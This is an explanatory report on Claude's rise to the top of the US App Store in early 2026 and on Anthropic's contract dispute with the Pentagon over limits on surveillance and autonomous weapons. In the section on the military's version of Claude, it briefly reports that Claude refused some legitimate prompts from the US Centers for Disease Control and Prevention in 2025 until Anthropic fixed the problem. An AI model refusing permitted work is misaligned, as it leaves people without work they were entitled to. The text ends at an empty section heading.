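# Claude at the top of the App Store: the Pentagon dispute and the downloads of March 2026

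## What happened, and what an app chart measures

On Saturday 28 February 2026, Claude passed ChatGPT to become the top free iPhone app in the United States for the first time. Claude is a chatbot made by Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco. Its rival ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, turned chatbots into a mass product when it was released in late 2022. Axios reported in *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* that the change came after the government blacklisted Anthropic, which had refused to loosen its limits on military use of its models, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). ChatGPT returned to first place about nine days later.

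Claude's place at the top of the App Store did not mean that more Americans were using it than ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, a post for the data company Sensor Tower, Lee (2026) put ChatGPT's mobile audience at sixty times Claude's in those same days. An app can be first on the chart with far fewer users because the chart does not rank apps by how many people use them.

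### The Top Free chart

Apple runs 175 regional storefronts, and each customer uses the one for their home country. The Top Free chart ranks the free apps in one storefront, and paid apps have a separate chart. A US ranking therefore doesn't cover other countries, Google's store for Android phones, or people who use a chatbot in a web browser. While Claude led Apple's charts in the United States and Canada, ChatGPT was still first on Android, where Claude was fourth in the United States and second in Canada, according to EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS*.

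Apple has disclosed the basis of its "Top" charts, though not the formula. Apple's *App Store* (2025), a risk report required by EU law, states that the company selects apps for these charts by number of downloads over roughly the past 24 hours. The report describes Apple's European storefronts, so applying this to the American one is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Apple's *Learn more about search results and ranking* lists ratings, reviews and launch date as ranking factors, but for search results, not the charts.

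Apple keeps the rest private to make the charts harder to game, as John Gruber noted on his blog Daring Fireball (2026), so outsiders have to guess. Some of the most detailed guesses come from Apptopia, a firm that estimates app downloads and use from samples and models. Its *App store rank explained* argues that downloads alone probably decided rank until about 2014, when Apple and Google changed their methods because publishers with large advertising budgets could buy their way to the top. Apptopia believes that rank now depends on new users, how often and how long people use the app, and how fast these figures are growing, all averaged over four to seven days. Its main evidence is that Instagram stayed in the US top 20 on nearly every day of a two-year period, although most Americans who want it already have it. The marketing firm Fiksu saw signs of such a change in the summer of 2013,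 when apps with good ratings climbed without extra downloads, as MacRumors reported in *Apple Implementing Changes to App Store Rankings to Promote Better App Discovery* (2013). The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *Top of the App Store Pops*, suspects that how fast downloads are rising counts for more than how many there are, so an app that many people suddenly start to download can pass one with more downloads overall.

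Apple's account deserves more weight on the basic point because it is first-hand, recent and written for a regulator, while Apptopia's page relies on data from 2021. The Instagram argument is also weaker than it looks, because people download apps again when they replace a phone or reinstall one they had deleted, and Apple's one-line description leaves open whether those downloads count.

Still, that one line does not give the full formula, and the events of February do not fit it well. By Lee's figures, Claude led the chart from 28 February but overtook ChatGPT in US downloads only on 2 March. If the chart simply ranked the last day's downloads, the two dates should match. Lee does not limit the download figures to iPhones, so ChatGPT's lead on Android may have kept it ahead in the combined total. Apple may also reward acceleration, or Sensor Tower's estimate may have been a little off.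 Nobody outside Apple can tell which explanation is right. All the accounts describe the chart as a measure of recent activity rather than a count of an app's users.

Even the date when one app overtakes another can be uncertain. Live positions may change several times a day, while the tracking service AppFollow updates its ranks once a night, according to its *What Are Top Charts?*

### Five measures that news reports mixed up

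Coverage of the episode moved freely between five quantities:

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chart rank | An app's place among the free apps of one store in one country | The size of the gap to the next app |
| Downloads | Copies of the app that people fetch from a store in a given period | Whether anyone opens the app afterwards |
| Sign-ups | New accounts, on the web or in an app, anywhere in the world | Old customers who install the app for the first time |
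| Daily active users | People who open the app on a given day | People who use only the website |
| Uninstalls | Deletions of the app from phones | Whether the person also closed the account |

Axios, for instance, wrote that Claude had "hit No. 1 in U.S. app downloads" on the Saturday. That treats a chart rank as a download count, and by Sensor Tower's estimates Claude did not lead in downloads until the Monday. An Anthropic spokesperson told EMARKETER that the number of free Claude users had risen by more than 60% since January. This is a sixth quantity. It can differ from sign-ups, because some new accounts fall idle and some old ones become active again, and outsiders cannot check it against downloads.

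Percentages need the same care. Lee estimates that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% day-over-day on 28 February, to almost four times the previous day's number, but without that number we can't tell how many people deleted the app. A share depends on which apps are counted. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) gives ChatGPT 42% of US daily active users in February 2026, down from 57% the previous August, but the total covers only the seven largest chatbot apps. ChatGPT still had the largest share of the seven that month, even though Claude was at the top of the chart by the end of it.

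### Where the estimates come from

Apple and Google know how many times people download each app, and a developer knows the figures for its own apps. Everyone else has to estimate. An app-analytics firm usually starts from the public ranks, which it can collect for every country and category. Some developers also share their true download counts with the firm. It fits a curve to the ranks and counts of those apps, then uses the curve to estimate downloads for all the others.

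A simple version of the curve is a power law:

downloads = a × rank^(−b)

Here a is the number of downloads at first place and b sets how steeply downloads fall with rank. Suppose two firms looking at the same chart agree that first place takes 150,000 downloads a day, but one fits b = 0.8 and the other b = 0.7. For the app in tenth place, the first firm will report about 24,000 downloads a day and the second about 30,000, a quarter more.

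The method is weakest in the situation Claude was in. First place shows only that an app beat the one in second, and the margin could be a hundred downloads or a hundred thousand. According to Apptopia, firms in its industry also use four to seven days of past data to estimate a single day's downloads. That works well for an app with steady demand, but when demand jumps overnight, the estimate is likely to be too low on the first day and too high once the rush has passed.

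Chart rank is little help in estimating daily active users or uninstalls. For these, firms commonly use panels, groups of people whose phones report which apps they open, and scale up the results to the whole population. These estimates are least reliable for small apps. In a panel of 100,000 phones, an app that one person in 200 opens each day will appear on about 500, and chance alone can shift that count by about 9% either way. A panel can also over-represent one kind of person, and making it larger does not correct that.

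Two competent firms can publish different numbers for the same app and day because their panels and curves differ. Often, though, they have counted different things. One figure may cover only iPhones while the other covers both stores, or one may cover the United States while the other covers the world. Firms may also treat repeat downloads by the same person differently.

### How a small app can lead for a week

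A hypothetical example shows how much an app's chart rank can differ from the size of its user base. A chatbot called Big has 50 million American users, and another called Small has 1 million. Most people who want Big already have it, so it gets a steady 120,000 iPhone downloads a day. Small normally gets 20,000. When Small makes the news, its downloads jump to 150,000 on the first day and are 180,000, 170,000, 155,000, 140,000, 130,000 and 125,000 over the next six. They drop to 110,000 on the eighth day and fall by another 10,000 each day after that.

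If the chart ranks apps by each day's downloads, and no other app does better than these two, Small is first for seven days. In that week it gets 1.05 million downloads and Big gets 840,000. If every download brings a new user and nobody leaves, Small then has 2.05 million users and Big has 50.84 million, so Big is still about twenty-five times as large when it returns to first place.

A different ranking rule would change when Small leads, but not the conclusion. If the chart used a seven-day average of downloads, Small would take the lead only on the sixth day and lose it after the tenth. By then, its daily downloads would have been below Big's for three days.

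The download figures in the example are realistic. During the coronavirus pandemic, Sensor Tower estimated that a non-game app needed 156,000 downloads in a day to reach No. 1 in the United States, according to iDrop News' *Here's What It Takes for an App to Beat the Rest*. A developer interviewed for David Pierce's *The biggest app in the whole wide world* in The Verge guessed 200,000.

Short runs at the top, like Claude's of about nine days, are also normal. Of the 568 chart-topping apps on Pierce's list, 478 stayed there for ten days or fewer, including 130 that stayed for a single day.

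One of these short-lived No. 1 apps, Focus Friend, displaced ChatGPT only six months before Claude did. It is a timer that helps people concentrate, and it belongs to the YouTuber Hank Green, who promoted it to his followers in August 2025. *The App That Dethroned ChatGPT Isn't What You'd Expect* (Appfigures, 2025) estimates that it gained 1.4 million downloads in a week across both stores. Two weeks in, Appfigures found it at No. 48.

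### DeepSeek, and Elon Musk's complaint

Claude was not the first rival chatbot to take the top place from ChatGPT. On 27 January 2025 Gruber (2025) recorded the app of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, at No. 1 in the United States, with ChatGPT at No. 2. Siegler warned at the time against reading this as proof that DeepSeek was the most popular app. He also pointed out that Apple and Google had still not restored the apps of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to their American stores after the brief US ban on TikTok that month. Some of the usual leaders were therefore missing, so other apps faced less competition for the top ranks.

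DeepSeek's success undercuts a later claim by Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. On 11 August 2025 Musk wrote on X that Apple "makes it impossible for any AI company besides OpenAI to reach #1", called this a clear antitrust violation and threatened to sue. ChatGPT was then first on the Top Free chart, Grok sixth and Google's Gemini 57th, according to *Apple has a new AI problem* (Smith, 2025). Musk also asked why Apple had left X and Grok out of its "Must Have" selection. Apple's editors choose the apps in that selection, whereas the charts are based on downloads.

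Taken literally, the complaint was wrong when Musk made it. Smith pointed out that DeepSeek had reached the top months after Apple announced its partnership with OpenAI, which built ChatGPT into the iPhone's software. Daring Fireball argued more generally that a company rigging its charts would be unlikely to rank its rivals so well: Google had six apps on Apple's list of the top iPhone apps of 2025, and Meta had four. This is weaker evidence, since Apple could treat Google's and Meta's apps fairly and still favour one chatbot over another. Claude's rise bears on the charge more directly, because Claude was a competing chatbot and overtook ChatGPT while Apple's partnership with OpenAI was in place.

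The partnership may still have given ChatGPT an unfair advantage short of a guaranteed first place, which is closer to what Musk's companies later alleged in court. They sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas on 25 August 2025, seeking billions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk Taps Two Boutique Law Firms for Apple, OpenAI Battle* (2025). They argued that Apple had shut out other chatbots by giving ChatGPT an exclusive place in its Apple Intelligence features, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026). The judge dismissed the claims against Apple on 14 September 2026 at the request of Musk's companies, which had resolved them on undisclosed terms, as Katz (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*. The claims against OpenAI are due before a jury in Fort Worth in March 2027, according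 to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on Reuters.

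## Claude's climb before the break with the Pentagon, January and February 2026

At the end of 2025 few Americans used the Claude app, but some of those who did spent hours a day in it. In December it had under 2% of the daily US users of the seven largest chatbot apps, according to Apptopia. The app had started slowly. Its iPhone version got 183,000 downloads worldwide in its first 11 days in May 2024, according to Appfigures' *Competing with ChatGPT on Mobile is Harder Than Anthropic Thought* (2024). A later Appfigures post, *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* (Ariel, 2026), estimates that Claude got about 1.2 million downloads a month through most of 2025. ChatGPT got 56 million in January 2026.

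Claude's app earned a lot for its number of users. Ariel estimates that Anthropic's monthly income from the app, after Apple's and Google's fees, rose from $2.1 million in March 2025 to $6.2 million in December, while downloads hardly moved. *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026), by the consulting firm Charles River Associates, found that Claude had about a twenty-fifth as many app users as Google's Gemini worldwide but took in 61% more mobile revenue.

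The time people spent in the app also rose. Apptopia estimates that the heaviest 10% of Claude users averaged 186 minutes a day in December, up from 39 in June, while ChatGPT's heaviest 10% averaged 139. Claude's daily users overall averaged 34.7 minutes in January, the most of any chatbot app Apptopia tracked. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* gives November averages of 17 minutes for ChatGPT and about 11 for Gemini.

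The December average of 186 minutes probably comes from very few phones. If 500 phones in a panel open an app each day, the heaviest tenth is only 50 people, and a handful of programmers who leave Claude running all day could raise the average substantially. By February the average had fallen to 98 minutes, according to *ChatGPT loses ground as rivals gain share in U.S. chatbot market* (Love, 2026). Lighter users may have entered the group as the app grew and lowered its average, or the December figure may have been a fluke.

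### ChatGPT was already losing share to Gemini and Grok

ChatGPT's share of US daily users fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later. The Apptopia data behind those figures first appeared in a newsletter by Kantrowitz (2026), in *New Data*. Together with Apptopia's later briefs, they give this picture:

| App | January 2025 | August 2025 | January 2026 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
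| ChatGPT | 69.1% | 57% | 45.3% | 42% |
| Gemini | 14.7% | about 13% | 25.2% | 25% |
| Grok | 1.6% | 12% | 15.2% | over 15% |
| Claude | – | – | 1.5% | nearly 4% |

Most of the share ChatGPT lost before August matches Grok's gain, and most of what it lost afterwards matches Gemini's. In *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, Nolan (2026) reports that Google released its Gemini 3 model and a popular image generator late in the year, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an eight-week "code red" in December. Claude accounted for very little of ChatGPT's 24-point loss, since its entire share in January was 1.5 points.

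ChatGPT's share fell over the year, but its number of users may still have grown. Apptopia says the chatbot app market grew 152% in those twelve months. If that refers to daily users, ChatGPT's daily users rose by about 65%. But Apptopia also estimates that ChatGPT's US daily users fell in each of the four months to February.

Apptopia's January brief put ChatGPT's share of US daily users at about 35%, ten points lower than the firm's next brief did, perhaps because the January brief counted more apps in the total.

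People were also adding chatbots, often without giving up the ones they already used. According to Kantrowitz, about a fifth of chatbot users had at least two of the apps by the end of 2025, up from 5% two years earlier. Apptopia estimated that 58.3% of Claude's users were also using ChatGPT in January.

### Two climbs with a dip between them

Claude's rank on the US Top Free chart rose unevenly to first place. It was outside the top 100 in late January, at 124th on 28 January according to Lee and 131st two days later according to PhoneArena's *The top free U.S. App Store app gets to number one*, which also uses Sensor Tower data. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) puts it at 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements came out. It first entered the top ten on 13 February, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top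 of the App Store* (2026). The last two ranks before the break come from Firstpost's *Claude tops US App store as Anthropic clashes with Pentagon* (2026), which credits CNBC and Sensor Tower.

| Date | US Top Free rank | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 124th | Lee |
| 30 January | 131st | PhoneArena |
| Early February | about 42nd | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| 13 February | in the top ten for the first time | 9to5Mac |
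| 22 February | below 20th | Lee |
| 25 February | 6th | Firstpost |
| 26 February | 4th | Firstpost |

Lee's post for Sensor Tower describes Claude's arrival at No. 1 as a jump of more than 20 places from 22 February, which puts the app at 22nd or lower on that day. This dip is easy to miss because Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that Claude had stayed in the top ten ever since the Super Bowl advertisements. Press reports that draw on Sensor Tower also differ slightly. PhoneArena put Claude "in the 20s" for much of February, while Firstpost put it in the top 20 for most of the month. Lee's account is the best source, since it comes from the firm that collected the ranks.

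On 20 February Ariel wrote that Claude's downloads had not dropped below 200,000 a day since their peak. But Ariel's figures don't seem to be limited to American iPhones, so US demand may have cooled while demand elsewhere held up. Or Apple's formula may favour apps whose daily downloads are rising, in which case an app with high but level downloads would slide down the chart.

### The Super Bowl advertisement

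OpenAI confirmed on 16 January that it would test advertising in ChatGPT (PPC Land, *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot*). Anthropic responded on 4 February with a post, *Claude is a space to think*, which promised that Claude would stay free of ads. It also released four commercials, two of them for that Sunday's Super Bowl, which drew about 125 million US viewers.

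The commercials showed chatbots slipping sales pitches into their advice. In one, someone who wants help with self-improvement gets a plug for height-boosting insoles, according to ContentGrip's *Claude’s no-ads message goes viral after Super Bowl jab at ChatGPT*. Lichtenberg's *Scott Galloway on why that Anthropic Super Bowl ad got under Sam* (2026) quotes the slogan, "Ads are coming to AI, but not to Claude". The campaign was already news four days before the Super Bowl, when Altman called it "clearly dishonest" and said that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people (Ars Technica, *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads*, 2026).

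Ariel's estimates of daily downloads rose with the campaign, from about 63,000 in mid-January to 116,000 in early February, as Anthropic teased the advertisement on social media, and to more than 170,000 on game day, 8 February. About half of that increase therefore came before the game. The estimates peaked at 225,000 on 17 February.

How much the advertisement added depends on the starting point and on what one counts:

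- Downloads in the week of 8 to 14 February were 211% higher than in a week of mid-January, by Ariel's estimate.
- ContentGrip, also citing Appfigures, reports a 32% rise in downloads after the game and a jump from 41st to 7th place. The comparison is probably with the days just before, when the campaign had already lifted downloads.
- Daily active users rose 11% and visits to the website 6.5%, according to BNP Paribas data in EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic’s Claude 11%*.

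OpenAI and Google advertised during the same game, which allows a rough comparison. ChatGPT's daily users rose 2.7% and Gemini's 1.4%. Claude's rose by a far larger percentage, but from a much smaller base. The data firm Similarweb puts ChatGPT's daily app users at over 20 million and Claude's at under 2 million, according to Gold in *Anthropic’s Claude is suddenly the most popular iPhone app following Pentagon feud*. On those numbers, ChatGPT gained at least 540,000 daily users after the game and Claude at most 220,000.

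Ariel credits the advertisement with the whole increase in Claude's downloads because no rival had a similar increase. Between mid-January and Super Bowl week, ChatGPT's downloads fell 2%, Gemini's 12%, Grok's 15% and Perplexity's 18%, while DeepSeek's were flat. This rules out a general rush to chatbots, but not other causes specific to Claude, and Anthropic did several other things that month. Claude's downloads had also already risen before the campaign. Ariel's figure of 63,000 a day for that period comes to about 1.9 million a month, more than 50% above the usual rate in 2025.

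### New models, free features and paid installs

Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, in the same week as the commercials. *Gemini takes a bite out of ChatGPT share*, a Fortune newsletter of 6 February (Oreskovic, 2026), reports the release and mentions the model's strength in financial research. Claude rose from about 42nd into the top ten between 4 and 13 February, and because the model and the campaign both appeared in those nine days, the ranks can't show how much each contributed. A model for financial research seems less likely than a comic commercial to attract people who had never heard of Claude. But Gold also recalls that updates to Claude alarmed Wall Street about the future of software companies in the weeks before the break, which brought Claude to the attention of people who don't follow model releases.

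Anthropic also made some paid features free, including file creation and links to other apps. RobotDyn's *Anthropic Ups the Ante, Offering Premium Claude Features for Free* (2026) places this around the time ads began to appear in ChatGPT, in early February. Free features would do more to keep new users than to attract them. According to Gold, a tool for importing chat history from other chatbots was released on 27 February, too late to have helped Claude reach fourth place the day before.

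Apptopia attributes the climb mainly to product improvements and app-install campaigns, which are paid advertisements that link to an app's page in the store. It says Claude had been improving steadily since late January, before the commercials. But Apptopia gives no dates or spending figures for the campaigns, so they can't be matched to changes in Claude's rank. They could have contributed at any point in the month, including during the second climb.

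The dispute with the Pentagon may also have raised downloads, because the press was covering it by mid-February. Downloads peaked on 17 February, nine days after the game, which is late for a television commercial. Ariel attributes the peak to word of mouth and press coverage of the advertisement, but people were also seeing coverage of the Pentagon dispute that week. Claude was outside the top 20 on 22 February, when the dispute had already been public for some days, which is evidence against a large early effect.

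In the second climb, Claude went from below 20th to sixth in three days and to fourth a day later. Neither the Super Bowl nor any of the dated releases above fell in those days. The dispute was escalating that week, and an Anthropic spokesperson told CNN that sign-ups reached a record at the same time. The timing makes the dispute the most likely cause of at least part of this climb, even though the government had not yet blacklisted the company.

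### More users, and fewer of them leaving

Apptopia estimates that Claude's share of US daily users rose from about 1.5% in January to nearly 4% in February, and its worldwide share doubled. The last two days of February, after the break, can explain little of this rise. Lee estimates that Claude's US daily users grew 12% on 27 February and 5% on 28 February, or about 18% together. Even if Apptopia's 4% is for the end of the month, Claude's share would have been about 3.4% on the 26th. If it is a monthly average, those two days barely affected it.

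The Super Bowl weekend cannot account for most of Claude's growth either. BNP Paribas found an 11% jump after the game. If the total number of chatbot users held steady, Claude would need about nine such jumps in a row for its share to grow from 1.5% to nearly 4%. The advertisement may have kept attracting users for weeks, but Claude's growth was spread over the month.

Claude's churn, the percentage of users who stop using an app within a set period, also fell. Apptopia put it at 55% in August, the highest of any app it tracked, and 36% in February, tied with Grok for the second lowest after ChatGPT's 25%. Apptopia's head of research called this "the real signal", since people who try an app after seeing it in the news tend to leave.

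However, a rush of new users can make churn look better than it is. Suppose 46 of an app's 100 users leave within a month, a churn rate of 46%. If 100 newcomers join near the end of the month and the firm counts them, the rate drops to 23%, even though the same 46 people left. Apptopia does not say how it treats newcomers. But its January brief reported that Claude's churn had already fallen to 46% in December, when downloads had been flat for most of a year. About half of the improvement therefore came before the rush and is easier to trust.

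Even after this growth, Claude was a minor app in late February. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found that 6% of US adults surveyed from 17 to 23 February ever used Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT, 24% for Gemini and 8% for Grok. ChatGPT's lead over Claude was about sevenfold in that survey, more than tenfold in Apptopia's February shares and sixtyfold in Sensor Tower's estimate of mobile audience. Pew's figures include people who use only the website or use a chatbot only occasionally, which probably helps Claude because it has long been popular with programmers who work at a computer.

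## The contract dispute up to 27 February 2026

Months of talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon were breaking down in public between 22 and 26 February, while Claude climbed from below 20th to fourth on the US chart. The two sides disagreed about two limits on military use of Claude that Anthropic called its red lines: no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons.

### What the Pentagon had bought

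The Pentagon got Claude through two arrangements. In July 2025 Anthropic announced a two-year agreement to build prototypes for the department, worth at most $200 million and possibly much less. Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards with the same ceiling, according to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025).

Under the older arrangement, defence and intelligence agencies used Claude through Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software the US military uses widely. They had done so since November 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit Anthropic later brought. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers that can analyse Top Secret documents.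 A year later Claude was still the only AI model in use for the military's most sensitive work, Axios reported, although xAI had just signed a contract to bring Grok onto classified systems. A sudden break would therefore have disrupted the Pentagon's work more than the $200 million ceiling suggests.

Anthropic attached a usage policy to the military's version of Claude. It was looser than the public one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the same court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

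These limits depended only on the customer's promise to follow them. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, alter a model once the Pentagon had installed it, or switch it off. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also enforced the limits through safeguards inside its models. But the only monitoring tool that the District Court described in Claude Gov could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read its results. Training can still make a model refuse some requests. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to fix the problem.

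### From private talks to an ultimatum

In the autumn of 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses", or "all lawful purposes", as some officials put it. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines.

The two sides quarrelled early on over a hypothetical missile attack. In December Emil Michael, the under secretary leading the Pentagon's side of the talks, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would refuse to let Claude help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the administration, that Amodei told him to check with Anthropic during the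 attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every draft the company proposed had allowed missile defence. Michael later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call for permission in real time to go beyond a red line. Both accounts could be partly true if Anthropic spoke loosely of case-by-case exceptions at the meeting but exempted missile defence in its written drafts.

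On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into all its contracts for AI services. Officials had 180 days to do it, according to Carahsoft's *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, a summary for vendors. The order extended a demand on one company to all the Pentagon's AI suppliers, which probably left Michael less room to make an exception. The disagreement also began to reach the press, which quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars", a reference to the talks with Anthropic.

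Emails that became public through the lawsuit show that Michael and Amodei were far apart. On 15 January Amodei explained the proposed limits in detail and wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and were not meant to second-guess the military. Michael called the limits "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). The article also reports that Michael's financial disclosures listed stock in xAI, which has drawn scrutiny. But Hegseth had required every supplier to accept "any lawful use", so the demand did not originate with Michael alone.

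US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. On 13 February the Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude in the operation, through Palantir. Reuters could not verify this (*US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026), and Anthropic told Fox News that it could not comment on any specific operation (*US troops blasted through steel doors 'like it was like papier-mache'*).

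A conversation about the reported use damaged relations more than the use itself. According to Albergotti, an Anthropic employee asked Palantir what Claude had done in the raid, and a Palantir executive took this as disapproval and alerted the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing concern. In court, Michael cited a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, apparently from the same conversation. The District Court found nothing in the government's records to show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, the operation's legality or something else, and Michael pointed to no attempt to stop the use. This is weak evidence that Anthropic wanted to control operations, but officials who already disliked the company's terms could easily have taken the question as a sign that it would object next time.

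Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, with the Pentagon's top lawyer and four other senior officials present. Before the meeting, a defence official had told Axios, "The only reason we're still talking to these people is we need them." Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February (5:01 p.m. in the Pentagon's public statements) to accept "all lawful uses".

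Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported the ultimatum that afternoon, within hours of its being issued. By the next day, Claude was sixth on the US chart.

Amodei refused on 26 February, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request." The Pentagon had offered new contract language, but Anthropic said it came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will" (O'Brien and Toropin, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*, 2026). Michael responded on X that Amodei had a "God-complex" and wanted to control the US military personally.

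### The red lines

In his statement, Amodei called the first limit "mass domestic surveillance". The limit left the military free to use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Amodei argued that the law has fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but a powerful model could combine them into a full picture of any person's life, automatically and for millions of people. Anthropic also gave the Pentagon a technical reason for the limit, which was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

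The second limit is on "fully autonomous weapons", which Amodei defined as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and choose and attack targets automatically. Amodei accepted partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. But Amodei wrote that today's AI systems are not reliable enough to run them and that the necessary safeguards don't exist yet. Axios described this limit as a ban on developing such weapons, which is broader than what Amodei wrote. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make these weapons more reliable, and said the Pentagon had not accepted.

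Better models would strengthen the case for the limit on mass surveillance, because they would make such surveillance easier. They would weaken the case for the limit on autonomous weapons, because greater reliability could resolve the objection to those weapons.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general with no obvious reason to side with Anthropic, supported the claim about reliability. He once led Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage and that Google abandoned after its employees protested. He called Anthropic's red lines "reasonable" and wrote that large language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings", least of all in fully autonomous weapons.

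### The Pentagon's case

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote that the department had no interest in either use that Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Pentagon officials objected to a private company writing the rules. Michael argued that the government, not technology firms, should have the final say, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Voters can replace government leaders but not Anthropic's management, and the military is bound by laws that elected lawmakers pass and courts enforce.

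The Pentagon also argued that exceptions added by a supplier are impractical, because officers have to consider the supplier's terms as well as the law, and words such as "mass" and "fully autonomous" are open to interpretation. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," an official told Albergotti. Even an exemption for missile defence is open to interpretation. Michael told Amodei that the military does not distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons, and a strike on a launcher about to fire, for example, could count as either. If several suppliers wrote their own exceptions, the military would also have to track which model it could use for what.

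Anthropic's best legal reply is that Parnell's assurance covers too little. If the government may legally buy Americans' location records in bulk, using Claude to analyse them could be a lawful purpose, and the clause the Pentagon wanted would allow it. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, first issued in 2012, which the Pentagon can rewrite. The department's lawyers would also usually be the first to judge whether a use was lawful, often in secret.

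The Pentagon can answer that updating outdated laws is up to Congress. The legal publication Lawfare made a similar point against both sides, arguing that Congress should set these rules rather than leave them to haggling between a defence secretary and the head of a startup. This is a good argument for legislation, but it doesn't show that, in the meantime, a company must sell its product for a use it considers dangerous.

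Anthropic could answer the charge that it wanted a veto over operations by pointing out that the Pentagon had accepted the same terms for almost a year and was free to buy from someone else. Amodei said in his statement that this choice was the department's prerogative, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch. Anthropic also had no technical means of interrupting an operation.

But switching was difficult because no other model was ready to replace Claude on classified systems. A contractual limit can also constrain people the supplier cannot monitor. Officials and contractors who knowingly break such a limit risk a lawsuit, so they may hold back in doubtful cases. The Pentagon wanted to avoid this hesitation.

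If the Pentagon wanted neither mass surveillance nor fully autonomous weapons, it could seemingly have ruled out both in the contract without giving up much. It probably didn't because an exception would have set a precedent, and Hegseth had just told every AI supplier to accept the broader clause. Anthropic had the better argument about surveillance, because Parnell's assurance left a real gap. The Pentagon had a stronger case for refusing to buy on Anthropic's terms. Anthropic never disputed its right to refuse, only the penalties that Hegseth threatened to add.

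### Three threats

The mildest was to cancel Anthropic's contract, which O'Brien and Toropin judged that the company could afford to lose.

Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president compel companies to accept and prioritise contracts for national defence. The government used it during the coronavirus pandemic to increase production of vaccines and ventilators. A senior defence official told Axios that the idea was to make Anthropic adapt Claude to the military's needs without any safeguards. A defence consultant thought Anthropic could challenge this in court, because the law speeds up the supply of commercial products, whereas the military's Claude was custom-built. Albergotti expected the Pentagon to use the law, but it never did.

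The remaining threat was to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never applied to an American company. Under the law that Hegseth later cited, the defence secretary can exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if an adversary might use its products for sabotage or spying. The designation could do far more damage than a cancelled contract, because other companies that work with the Pentagon might have to certify that they did not use Claude in that work. Anthropic later estimated that the designation and related restrictions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone.

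Amodei called the last two threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. A supplier can be both indispensable and untrustworthy, but if the Pentagon really feared that Anthropic might sabotage its systems, it would be strange to force the company to build a special model for them.

### The announcements of 27 February

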